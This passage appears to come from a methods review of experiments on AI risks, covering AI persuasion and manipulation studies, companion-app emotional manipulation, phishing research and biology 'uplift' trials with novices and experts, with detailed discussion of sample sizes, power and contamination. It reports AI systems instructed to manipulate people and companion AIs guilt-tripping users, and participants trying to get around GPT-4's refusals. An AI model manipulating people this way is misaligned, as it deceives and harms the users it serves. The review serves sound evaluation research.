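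The table compares the cards with the version of the AI told to manipulate. The first two columns cover only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Subject | Switched sides, AI | Switched sides, cards | Committed bonus money, AI | Committed bonus money, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 65% | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Supplements | 55% | 46% | 11% | 10% |

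The AI affected participants' opinions much more than what they did with their money, and the difference in money was clearly more than chance only for investments. This may be partly because the two measures count different things. The investment measure counted everyone who invested their bonus, whichever fund they had settled on, so it included people who resisted the AI and backed their own plan. Investing was also not necessarily a mistake, since the dollar could double, stay the same or halve, and would be worth $1.17 on average if those outcomes were equally likely.

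Manipulating more often did not reliably make the AI more persuasive. On public policy, the version told to manipulate used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its messages and the other version did so in 8.8%, but the two were about equally persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in five of 12. But these comparisons pool the people who talked to the AI with those who read the cards, so they also reflect differences in how often people would donate without talking to the AI. The policies, funds, bonuses and online panels also varied by country. The conclusion may well be right, but testing it requires comparing the treatment effects across countries.

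### Hypothetical choices, small stakes and field tests

In the cheapest design, participants only imagine being misled. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers paid members of CloudResearch's Connect panel $1 to imagine using a companion app. Participants read an exchange in which a user says goodbye and the AI replies. In some versions, the AI tries to make the user feel guilty or afraid of missing out. Participants then rated how manipulative the reply was and whether they would stop using the app. Researchers can use this design to safely test tactics that would be cruel to use on real users. It measures how people judge a tactic they can see, but someone who disapproves of a tactic when reading about it may still give in when a companion they have talked to for a year uses it.

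Small stakes bring an experiment closer to real behaviour, and many researchers use them for this reason. In a review of 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) counts 36 that state a purpose for using incentives, mostly to make the experiment more lifelike. Stakes work only if participants believe they are real. To protect the cover story, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to search the web for the books. Both teams removed the ordinary defence of looking something up before paying for it.

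The sums are also tiny compared with real losses. According to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. People are presumably more careful with $33,000 than with $1, so experiments with small stakes could overstate the danger. But no panel study imitates the way a real scammer can spend months on one victim and drop anyone who seems doubtful.

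A field test reaches people during their normal lives. The phishing emails arrived among the volunteers' other mail, and nobody paid them to read one. Even so, the researchers had to stop at the click, since they could not ethically take anyone's savings. The harm from a scam depends on several steps:

average loss per person approached = share who respond × share of those who then pay × average loss among those who pay

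Heiding and Lermen measured something close to the first share. Gressel and colleagues approximated the second with a free app, among people who had agreed to chat every day. Multiplying 11% by 46% would not give the success rate of an AI scam, because the two figures come from different people, tricks and kinds of consent. To link the steps, researchers would have to follow the same people from an unexpected first message to a request that costs them money, then refund them.

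Asking for consent can make some participants wary. Researchers can reduce this wariness by describing the study only in general terms, as a study of covert political persuasion did with registered voters. Telling people nothing would remove it, but a team that experimented on Reddit users without telling them met fierce ethical objections.

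## Novices in trials of capability uplift

The result of an uplift experiment depends heavily on how skilled the participants were before they got the AI. In biology, much of the worry is about novices, who lack the training to make a dangerous organism but might manage it with expert advice. By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tests did not measure whether a beginner could use the same knowledge in a laboratory.

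### Who took part in the Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this in the trial that Hong and colleagues report. It advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults who could follow written safety rules in English and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They also had to be free for four hours every weekday from late June to late August 2025, a schedule that suits students on summer break better than people with jobs.

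The participants were 23 or 24 years old on average. About half came from the biological sciences, so many already knew the subject, but participants averaged 5 points or less out of 30 on a questionnaire about laboratory experience. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a general population average of 100, which puts the typical participant ahead of about five people in six. The trial therefore measured AI's effect on bright young beginners in a university city.

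Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. The paper gives no amounts, so readers can't judge how much the money encouraged people to stay or try hard. Before random assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI. Participants in both groups then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

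Attendance was good for such a demanding study. In each group, 64 people came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Losses were similar across groups, so attrition gives little reason to doubt the comparison.

### Four people against five

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

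The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling of the success rate.

A power calculation shows how large an effect a trial of this size could reliably detect. A common approximation converts each success rate p to 2 × arcsin(√p), which makes differences at low and high rates comparable. With n people in each group, the smallest difference on this scale that a trial will usually detect is

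(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 76 people per group, the result is 0.454. A success rate of 6.6% converts to 0.519, so the AI group would have needed to reach 0.973, which converts back to about 22%, more than triple the original rate. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped, and on that one-sided test the AI group would have needed to reach about 20%.

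The researchers had expected much higher success rates. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of novices would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of 150 people is large enough to detect a gap that wide. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. These estimates were all too high, and because so few novices finished, there were very few successes to compare between the groups.

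A trial would need about 314 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The original trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to the METR post, whose author helped run the trial. The post argues that the need for skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Most costs were fixed, so a trial four times as large might not cost four times as much, though it would need more bench space or more time.

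The post also gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. That is almost exactly the rise from 6.6% to 22%, so repeating the trial with the same number of participants would probably detect it but could easily miss a smaller rise.

### Success at individual tasks

More people completed the individual tasks, which makes those results more informative:

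| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people with good attendance, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result of this strength is suggestive at best.

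They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so the results for each step aren't independent. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Overall, AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data don't establish that.

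The same people tended to succeed at several tasks. At least four people in one group and five in the other both assembled DNA and produced the virus, since that many completed all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, only about two people in each group would have managed both. Individual ability or persistence evidently mattered a great deal. People with higher reasoning scores were also more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that with a less able sample, success rates would have been even lower and researchers would have learned even less about AI.

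Participants often made limited use of the AI. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could analyse images. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. According to the METR post, one reason trials may underestimate what AI makes possible in other settings is that participants are slow to learn to use it. However, participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

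### Higher scores on computer-based tasks

A study by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models, found a much larger benefit. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, again with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

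The 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. That multiplies the odds by about four and accuracy by about three and a half, which is still a large effect. On a test of practical virology, average scores were 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it.

The study had two groups of participants. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. By the study's planned numbers, they would have given nearly 400 answers. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience were each assigned to one condition and usually did a single long task. The first design is efficient because comparing each person with and without AI removes differences in ability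 between people. But the answers are much stronger evidence about those ten people than about novices in general.

### Why the two results differ

The choice of AI models explains little of the difference between the two studies' results, because both offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the confidence intervals barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times the 5% baseline. The interval for the main laboratory result corresponds to a success rate 0.24 to 2.62 times as high.

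The type of task is probably the main reason that results differ between written tests and laboratory work. On a written question, a participant who copies a correct answer from the AI gets full marks, even without understanding it. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while assisted novices averaged 25%. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from participants passing on the AI's knowledge, with some loss. In a laboratory, participants also have to carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong and try again.

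The trial's results don't fit a simple contrast between desk work and laboratory work. The laboratory group with AI had its clearest advantage in growing cells, which takes manual skill and a trained eye. AI brought no gain in final success at assembling DNA, a task that relies more on analysing sequences, because the 2025 models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Later models may well do better at this, so the trial's result may not hold for AI systems available in late 2026.

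AI also showed no benefit on one of the computer-based tasks, a virology design problem for which participants received the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding the paper would have been the hard part. If so, how much AI adds depends on what the control group can already find. The result is unreliable, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

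Differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' novices were new to biology, but some had experience of testing AI models or writing instructions for them, and the paper describes its participants as ranging up to "expert red teamers", people who probe AI systems for weaknesses. Most of the laboratory participants had a four-hour course and whatever they had picked up elsewhere. If skill with AI makes it more useful, Zhang and colleagues' sample would show a larger effect than a sample of ordinary beginners. In the results for growing cells, Hong and colleagues found no evidence that previous AI use, biology experience or reasoning ability changed the effect, but with 153 people they could easily have missed such a pattern.

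The time allowed could have either narrowed or widened the gap between people with and without AI. The laboratory participants had 156 hours, while the computer-based tasks allowed 1.5 to 13 hours. Extra time lets people without AI catch up by watching videos and learning from failed attempts. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, scores without AI hardly rose as people kept working, while scores with AI improved on most tests, so more hours at the computer might not have closed the gap. In the laboratory, eight weeks was too short for most people to finish, and a longer trial might have turned the AI group's progress on early steps into completed work.

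The effect of incentives is the hardest to judge because neither study randomly varied pay. Most of the people who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. A person without AI then has little reason to struggle with a question that looks impossible, while someone with AI can get a plausible answer with almost no effort. This could exaggerate the benefit of AI. Rewarding correct answers might shrink the gap between the groups, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

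### A pilot with ten people, and other small samples

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had already run a pilot study in a laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The participants had two attempts at a three-day task with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. The final test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without had made the right product.

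The groups' results differ by only one person. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so some successes in both groups were partly due to human help. With five people per group, the approximation used above suggests that a study would reliably detect an effect only if AI raised success from 20% to about 95%, though the approximation is rough at this size. Ten people are therefore too few to estimate how much AI helps, and Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance. They learned, for example, that an early version of the setup repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

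Samples of this size are common. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared their own study with earlier ones by RAND, an American research organisation, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and others. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The main entries are:

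| Study | Participants | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Desk |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Desk |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Desk |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Desk |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Desk |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Desk |

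In the largest trial, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights divided participants among four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups, which left only 35 to 49 people in each combination. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable work. This low yield shows how hard it is to recruit people who have some relevant education but not too much. Participants wrote plans for experts to grade but did not carry them out. By the study's own criteria, the pre-release model gave a material benefit only in the radiological domain.

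### Control participants who use AI

A control participant who secretly uses AI makes the two groups more alike. If a share c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment group does, then

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

If 20% of the control group cheated, for example, a true effect of 15 percentage points would appear as 12.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites on the devices and network that the control group used. They also forbade participants to study the tasks at home, but couldn't monitor them there. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 people in the control group said they had never used AI during the study, two had used it once, two had used it occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Removing the four who admitted using it changed none of the conclusions. If those four and the seven who gave no answer had all used AI and got its full benefit, a true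 effect of 15 points would still have appeared as about 13. Contamination could therefore explain why the trial found no overall benefit only if many participants lied in the survey, which is possible, since people who break a rule have a reason to deny it.

Zhang and colleagues could record every AI query on their own platform but not what participants did elsewhere. They argue that hourly staff with no bonus at stake had little reason to cheat. This is reasonable, though participants could still have cheated to save effort.

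People can also encounter AI without looking for it, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search tab that leaves them out. Both teams compared AI with an internet that few people still use, which is the right comparison for measuring what AI adds in total. To learn what one more chatbot adds for people who already have AI summaries in every search, a regulator would need a control group that keeps the summaries, and would probably find a smaller effect.

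Researchers also cannot remove what people learned from AI before the trial. As chatbots spread, novices who have never studied with one become harder to recruit. Previous use might help control participants if it taught them how to break down a technical problem, or treatment participants if it taught them how to question an AI. Researchers can ask about previous use and try to balance it between the groups, as Gupta and colleagues did.

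### Students in place of people who intend harm

Nobody can recruit a random sample of would-be attackers, and Romero-Severson and colleagues think recruiting a representative group is probably impossible. They expect most such studies to use college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. They also consider using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it may attract people who approach the work differently because of the money.

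The differences between students and attackers bias the result in different directions. Active Site's participants were probably better at reasoning than most would-be attackers, and many had studied biology. They also received a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which anyone acting alone would have to obtain. The trial did not test whether AI helps with that. The success rates in both groups may therefore be higher than a lone novice's would be.

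On the other hand, the trial banned help from other people, ended after eight weeks and gave participants no reason to care about the result beyond pay and curiosity. Someone with a strong motive could hire an assistant, work for years and keep learning how to get more out of the AI. The participants who attended nearly every session come closest to determined people, and among them four of 64 succeeded with AI and five of 64 without it. But good attendance is a weak proxy for years of commitment, and these counts are no larger than the earlier ones.

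A difference between participants and malicious users matters for the measured effect of AI only if it changes how much AI helps. Persistence could easily be one such difference, because a determined person would keep going after a wrong answer that makes a paid student give up. Researchers could test part of this by randomly offering some participants a large bonus for success and seeing whether AI helps them more. They could not test malice itself, and ethics boards would rightly expect them to screen out applicants who showed any.

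### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some people object that novices are the wrong participants because skilled people are more dangerous. A novice whose chance of success rises slightly from almost zero may still never harm anyone, while a trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps. The METR post says that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat, and that many future studies, such as those on whether AI helps teams of experts with novel weapons, will be substantially harder to run.

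Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving skilled people out. They argue that such people can already plan or carry out an attack without AI, so including them would mix existing ability with the benefit of the model. They also note that most companies' safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people to pose a credible threat when they otherwise could not. OpenAI's framework, for example, refers to "novice actors".

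The first reason is weak. Comparison with a control group subtracts existing ability, whatever its level, and a skilled person who could do one thing unaided may need help with something harder. The second reason is better, but it defends novice trials as a test of a particular rule, and that rule may be too narrow. Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with no relevant education in every area except nuclear weapons, because they doubted that such people could act on an AI's advice. So their "non-experts" had typically taken at least one college course in a related science but had no degree in it.

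The disagreement is partly about numbers. For any group of people,

extra successes = number who try × rise in each person's chance of success

Suppose that 10,000 novices attempted a task and AI raised their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would add 10 successes. If 100 skilled people attempted it and AI raised their chance from 20% to 35%, that would add 15. These figures are invented, and with different ones the novices could add more successes than the skilled people. A trial can estimate how much AI raises one group's chance of success, but not how many people in that group would try.

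Novice trials are useful even to someone who worries mainly about experts. Before the Active Site trial, specialists disagreed about how much beginners could achieve with the internet alone, and the 6.6% figure gives them a starting point. According to METR's post, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. That seems right for novices working alone with mid-2025 models. The result gives much less reason to lower estimates for trained teams, who could spot bad advice and ask better questions. Only trials that recruit such people can measure the risk from them.

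### What researchers should report about participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous capabilities. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to a model. Companies should state which kinds of people they are worried about, such as novices or experts. If they compare a model with people, they should also describe who those people were and how they were recruited.

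An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based partly on interviews. It recommends that researchers report how much AI training participants received and what experience they already had, as well as which models they could use, whether safeguards were on and whether they had extra tools. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only the treatment group could teach it some biology along with the AI skills. Active Site avoided this by training everyone before random assignment.

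*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials of any AI system and sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Under these guidelines, researchers should name the population they want to draw conclusions about, including whether its members are novices or experts and how familiar they are with AI. They should also say which tasks, settings and AI systems the result applies to, and what further evidence would justify a wider claim. The guidelines list heavy reliance on convenience samples as a threat to external validity, and secret AI use by the control group as a threat to internal validity.

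They also recommend using the same version of the AI for the whole trial. Hong and colleagues instead gave the AI group new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in the sixth or seventh week. This imitates real life, where people switch to better tools, but the result doesn't describe any single model. Companies release models much faster than anyone can complete a trial, so METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do.

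The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At that level, the better result for growing cells among people with good attendance would not count as established. A trial with 76 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a two-sided test only if AI raised success from 6.6% to about 28%, compared with 22% at the usual level. Few teams could recruit enough novices to detect a moderate effect at the stricter level, so researchers who adopt it will have to choose tasks that more beginners can finish, or combine results from several laboratories.

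## Experts as participants and as the standard of comparison

How far ahead of humans AI appears to be depends heavily on which humans researchers hire for the comparison, but it also depends on the AI model. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled earlier experiments and found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Six months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten elite debaters, including four world champions. Better AI models probably explain much of that change, since Hölbling and colleagues found that results varied with the model, the design of the conversation and the subject. The choice of humans can't explain it, because champions should be harder to beat than the people in most earlier experiments.

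### Crowdworkers with a small bonus

An AI looks more persuasive when the humans it is compared with have no reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid their human persuaders for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. (Other papers often cite this study under the name of Schoenegger, another of its lead authors.) In February 2025, they recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. The rest took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

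Quiz takers gave Claude's recommended answer 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' recommended answer 59.9% of the time. A persuader with no influence would score about 50%, because half the attempts argued for the wrong answer. Claude's influence therefore added about 17.5 points, and the humans' about 10. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), perhaps because most people would have got the right answer anyway.

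The human persuaders had a modest incentive. Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour, and the 50 most persuasive earned another £10. The average bonus across all 354 persuaders was £1.41. They had no time to prepare, and they wrote about 14 words per question while Claude wrote 70. The experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could out-argue ordinary panel members who had a small incentive, but it provides little evidence about skilled persuaders.

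This result depended on the AI and on how long people talked to it. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead (62.6% against 59.3%), although Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, so a one-question study would have made Claude look much stronger.

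### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues started from a similar group of crowdworkers and then hired progressively more skilled people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, persuadees rated a UK policy stance before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

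The table's last two columns are in points on the 100-point agreement scale. "Effect" is how far the group moved persuadees compared with the control conversation.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About £8 per conversation, plus prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
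| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About £8.50 per conversation, plus the same prizes | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About £10 per conversation, plus the same prizes | 16 hours of paid preparation in total, 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | The same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

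AI was more persuasive than every group, but its lead over the debaters was just over half its lead over random crowdworkers. AI's effect was about 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for the crowdworkers and 8.3 for the debaters. Someone could therefore report from the same experiments that AI is 2.7 or 1.6 times as persuasive as people, depending on the comparison group.

The tournament was a way to find talented amateurs. Over three weeks, 1,154 Prolific members held 9,475 conversations in four elimination rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth back. These winners moved people 2.5 points further than random crowdworkers did. We can't tell how much of the difference came from talent, because the winners also had twice the hourly pay, more practice and much larger bonuses. Inviting back a random sample of the losers on the same terms would have shown how much talent contributed.

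The debaters had the most advantages. They averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience, and they voted on which ten policy stances to argue, which the other groups then had to argue too. Their bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to AI, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15.

Forty-three debaters later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

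When each group of debaters is compared with the AI in its own experiment, the lead falls from 6.0 to 4.1. The table shows a smaller fall, from 4.6 to 4.1, but that is not a fair measure of the effect of coaching because the 4.6 pools several experiments and the 4.1 comes from one.

The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. They did no better than the tournament winners, who earned about a sixth as much per hour. But canvassing and competitive debating are mainly spoken skills, and the canvassers and debaters had to type here, so an expert at persuading people on a doorstep may have been only fairly good at it in a chat window.

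Dropout doesn't explain AI's lead. In the first two experiments, people talking to a human were somewhat more likely to leave before the final rating. But fewer than about 5% of all matched persuadees left early, and AI stayed ahead even under pessimistic assumptions about those who did.

### Length, speed and the ban on pasting

The AI's average reply had 294 words and began to arrive within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much length and speed mattered by making some of the AI models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them. The estimated difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

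The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that extra claims caused the extra persuasion. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, they can't say which mattered more.

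Whether the slowed AI is the fairer opponent depends on the question. A campaign deciding whether to hire debaters or use an AI would run the AI at full speed, so the AI's lead of 4 to 6 points is the relevant result. The tie with the slowed AI is more informative for someone who wants to know whether AI argues better than an expert in the same number of words.

The chat software may also have held the humans back. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in a chatbot's text, as debaters competing for £1,000 had good reason to do. Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The debaters had spent eight hours researching the issues, but they had to retype every fact they used in each conversation. At their usual pace, they would have needed more than eight minutes to type a reply as long as the AI's.

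Professionals who persuade people by text can normally paste in prepared answers. The tie suggests that AI's lead depends on how much it can write, so the ban on pasting could have put the humans at a considerable disadvantage. The ban was still reasonable, because researchers can't reliably detect AI-written text, and a contest in which some of the humans secretly used AI would be worthless. One compromise would be to have debaters write a stock of paragraphs under supervision beforehand and let them paste only from that.

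### Donations, and opinions months later

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm, AppcoUK, to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, persuadees could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that AI is more than three times as effective comes from the ratio of these effects. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects, 14.7 pence, is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

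The AI also benefited from earlier research, because it was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in a previous experiment. The threefold advantage may not carry over to ordinary fundraising, since only £1 was at stake.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Of the persuadees in the three political experiments, 2,782 (about 69%) rated their opinions once more, typically ten months after the conversation:

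| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real (0.4 to 3.3 points), while the humans' could easily be zero. The AI was still more persuasive, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A single conversation with a very persuasive AI therefore has little effect after most of a year, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

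### Individual differences behind the averages

An average for 56 debaters could hide one or two who beat the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by estimating a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, counting the 43 debaters who took part in both twice. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9, for a coached debater.

These estimates are deliberately cautious. Each debater had only about 18 conversations before coaching, so luck has a large influence on individual results, and the statistical model pulls unusual scores towards the group's average. If persuadees' changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the average of 18 conversations would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is larger than the AI's lead. When the researchers repeated the analysis without pulling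 scores towards the average, three of the 318 debaters came out significantly ahead of the AI, compared with about 16 that would do so by chance if everybody were exactly as good as the AI. There is therefore no sign that any debater was better than the AI, although the data couldn't identify such a debater with confidence.

The same analysis suggests that people within a group differ little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that held for crowdworkers, even a tournament that ranked everyone perfectly would have found winners only about 1.2 points better than average, since the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. More than half of the winners' 2.5-point advantage would then come from pay and practice. This rough estimate is a reason to doubt that hiring the best crowdworkers changes the comparison as much as motivating them does.

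The researchers divided persuadees into 49 subgroups based on 14 characteristics, and AI had a significant lead in 45 of them. The lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Among people who opposed the stance at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

These subgroups all consist of Prolific members, who averaged about four conversations each in the political experiments. AI also led in their first sessions, so its lead didn't come from their practice at being the target of persuasion. But all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, a family doctor, or a successful politician or salesperson might do better than any of them.

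### Biologists and students with GPT-4

In uplift trials, experts take part as users of the AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants answered written questions, and outside specialists graded the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

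In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The effect of expertise can't be separated from the effect of the safeguards, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

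Neither gain was statistically significant. With 25 people in each condition, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, by the usual calculation, was 2.8 × √(2/25), or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The researchers also had an unusual reason to keep the sample small, because every extra participant would learn something about weapons. They accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones and watched their screens.

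A company that tests its own product has to make choices that affect how safe the product looks. OpenAI tested many outcomes, so it applied a stricter standard of significance. This is normal scientific practice and reduces false alarms, but it also makes real dangers easier to miss. To its credit, OpenAI reports that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome, and it argues that missing a danger may be much worse than a false alarm in this kind of work. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far behind current models.

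### Programmers who didn't want to work without AI

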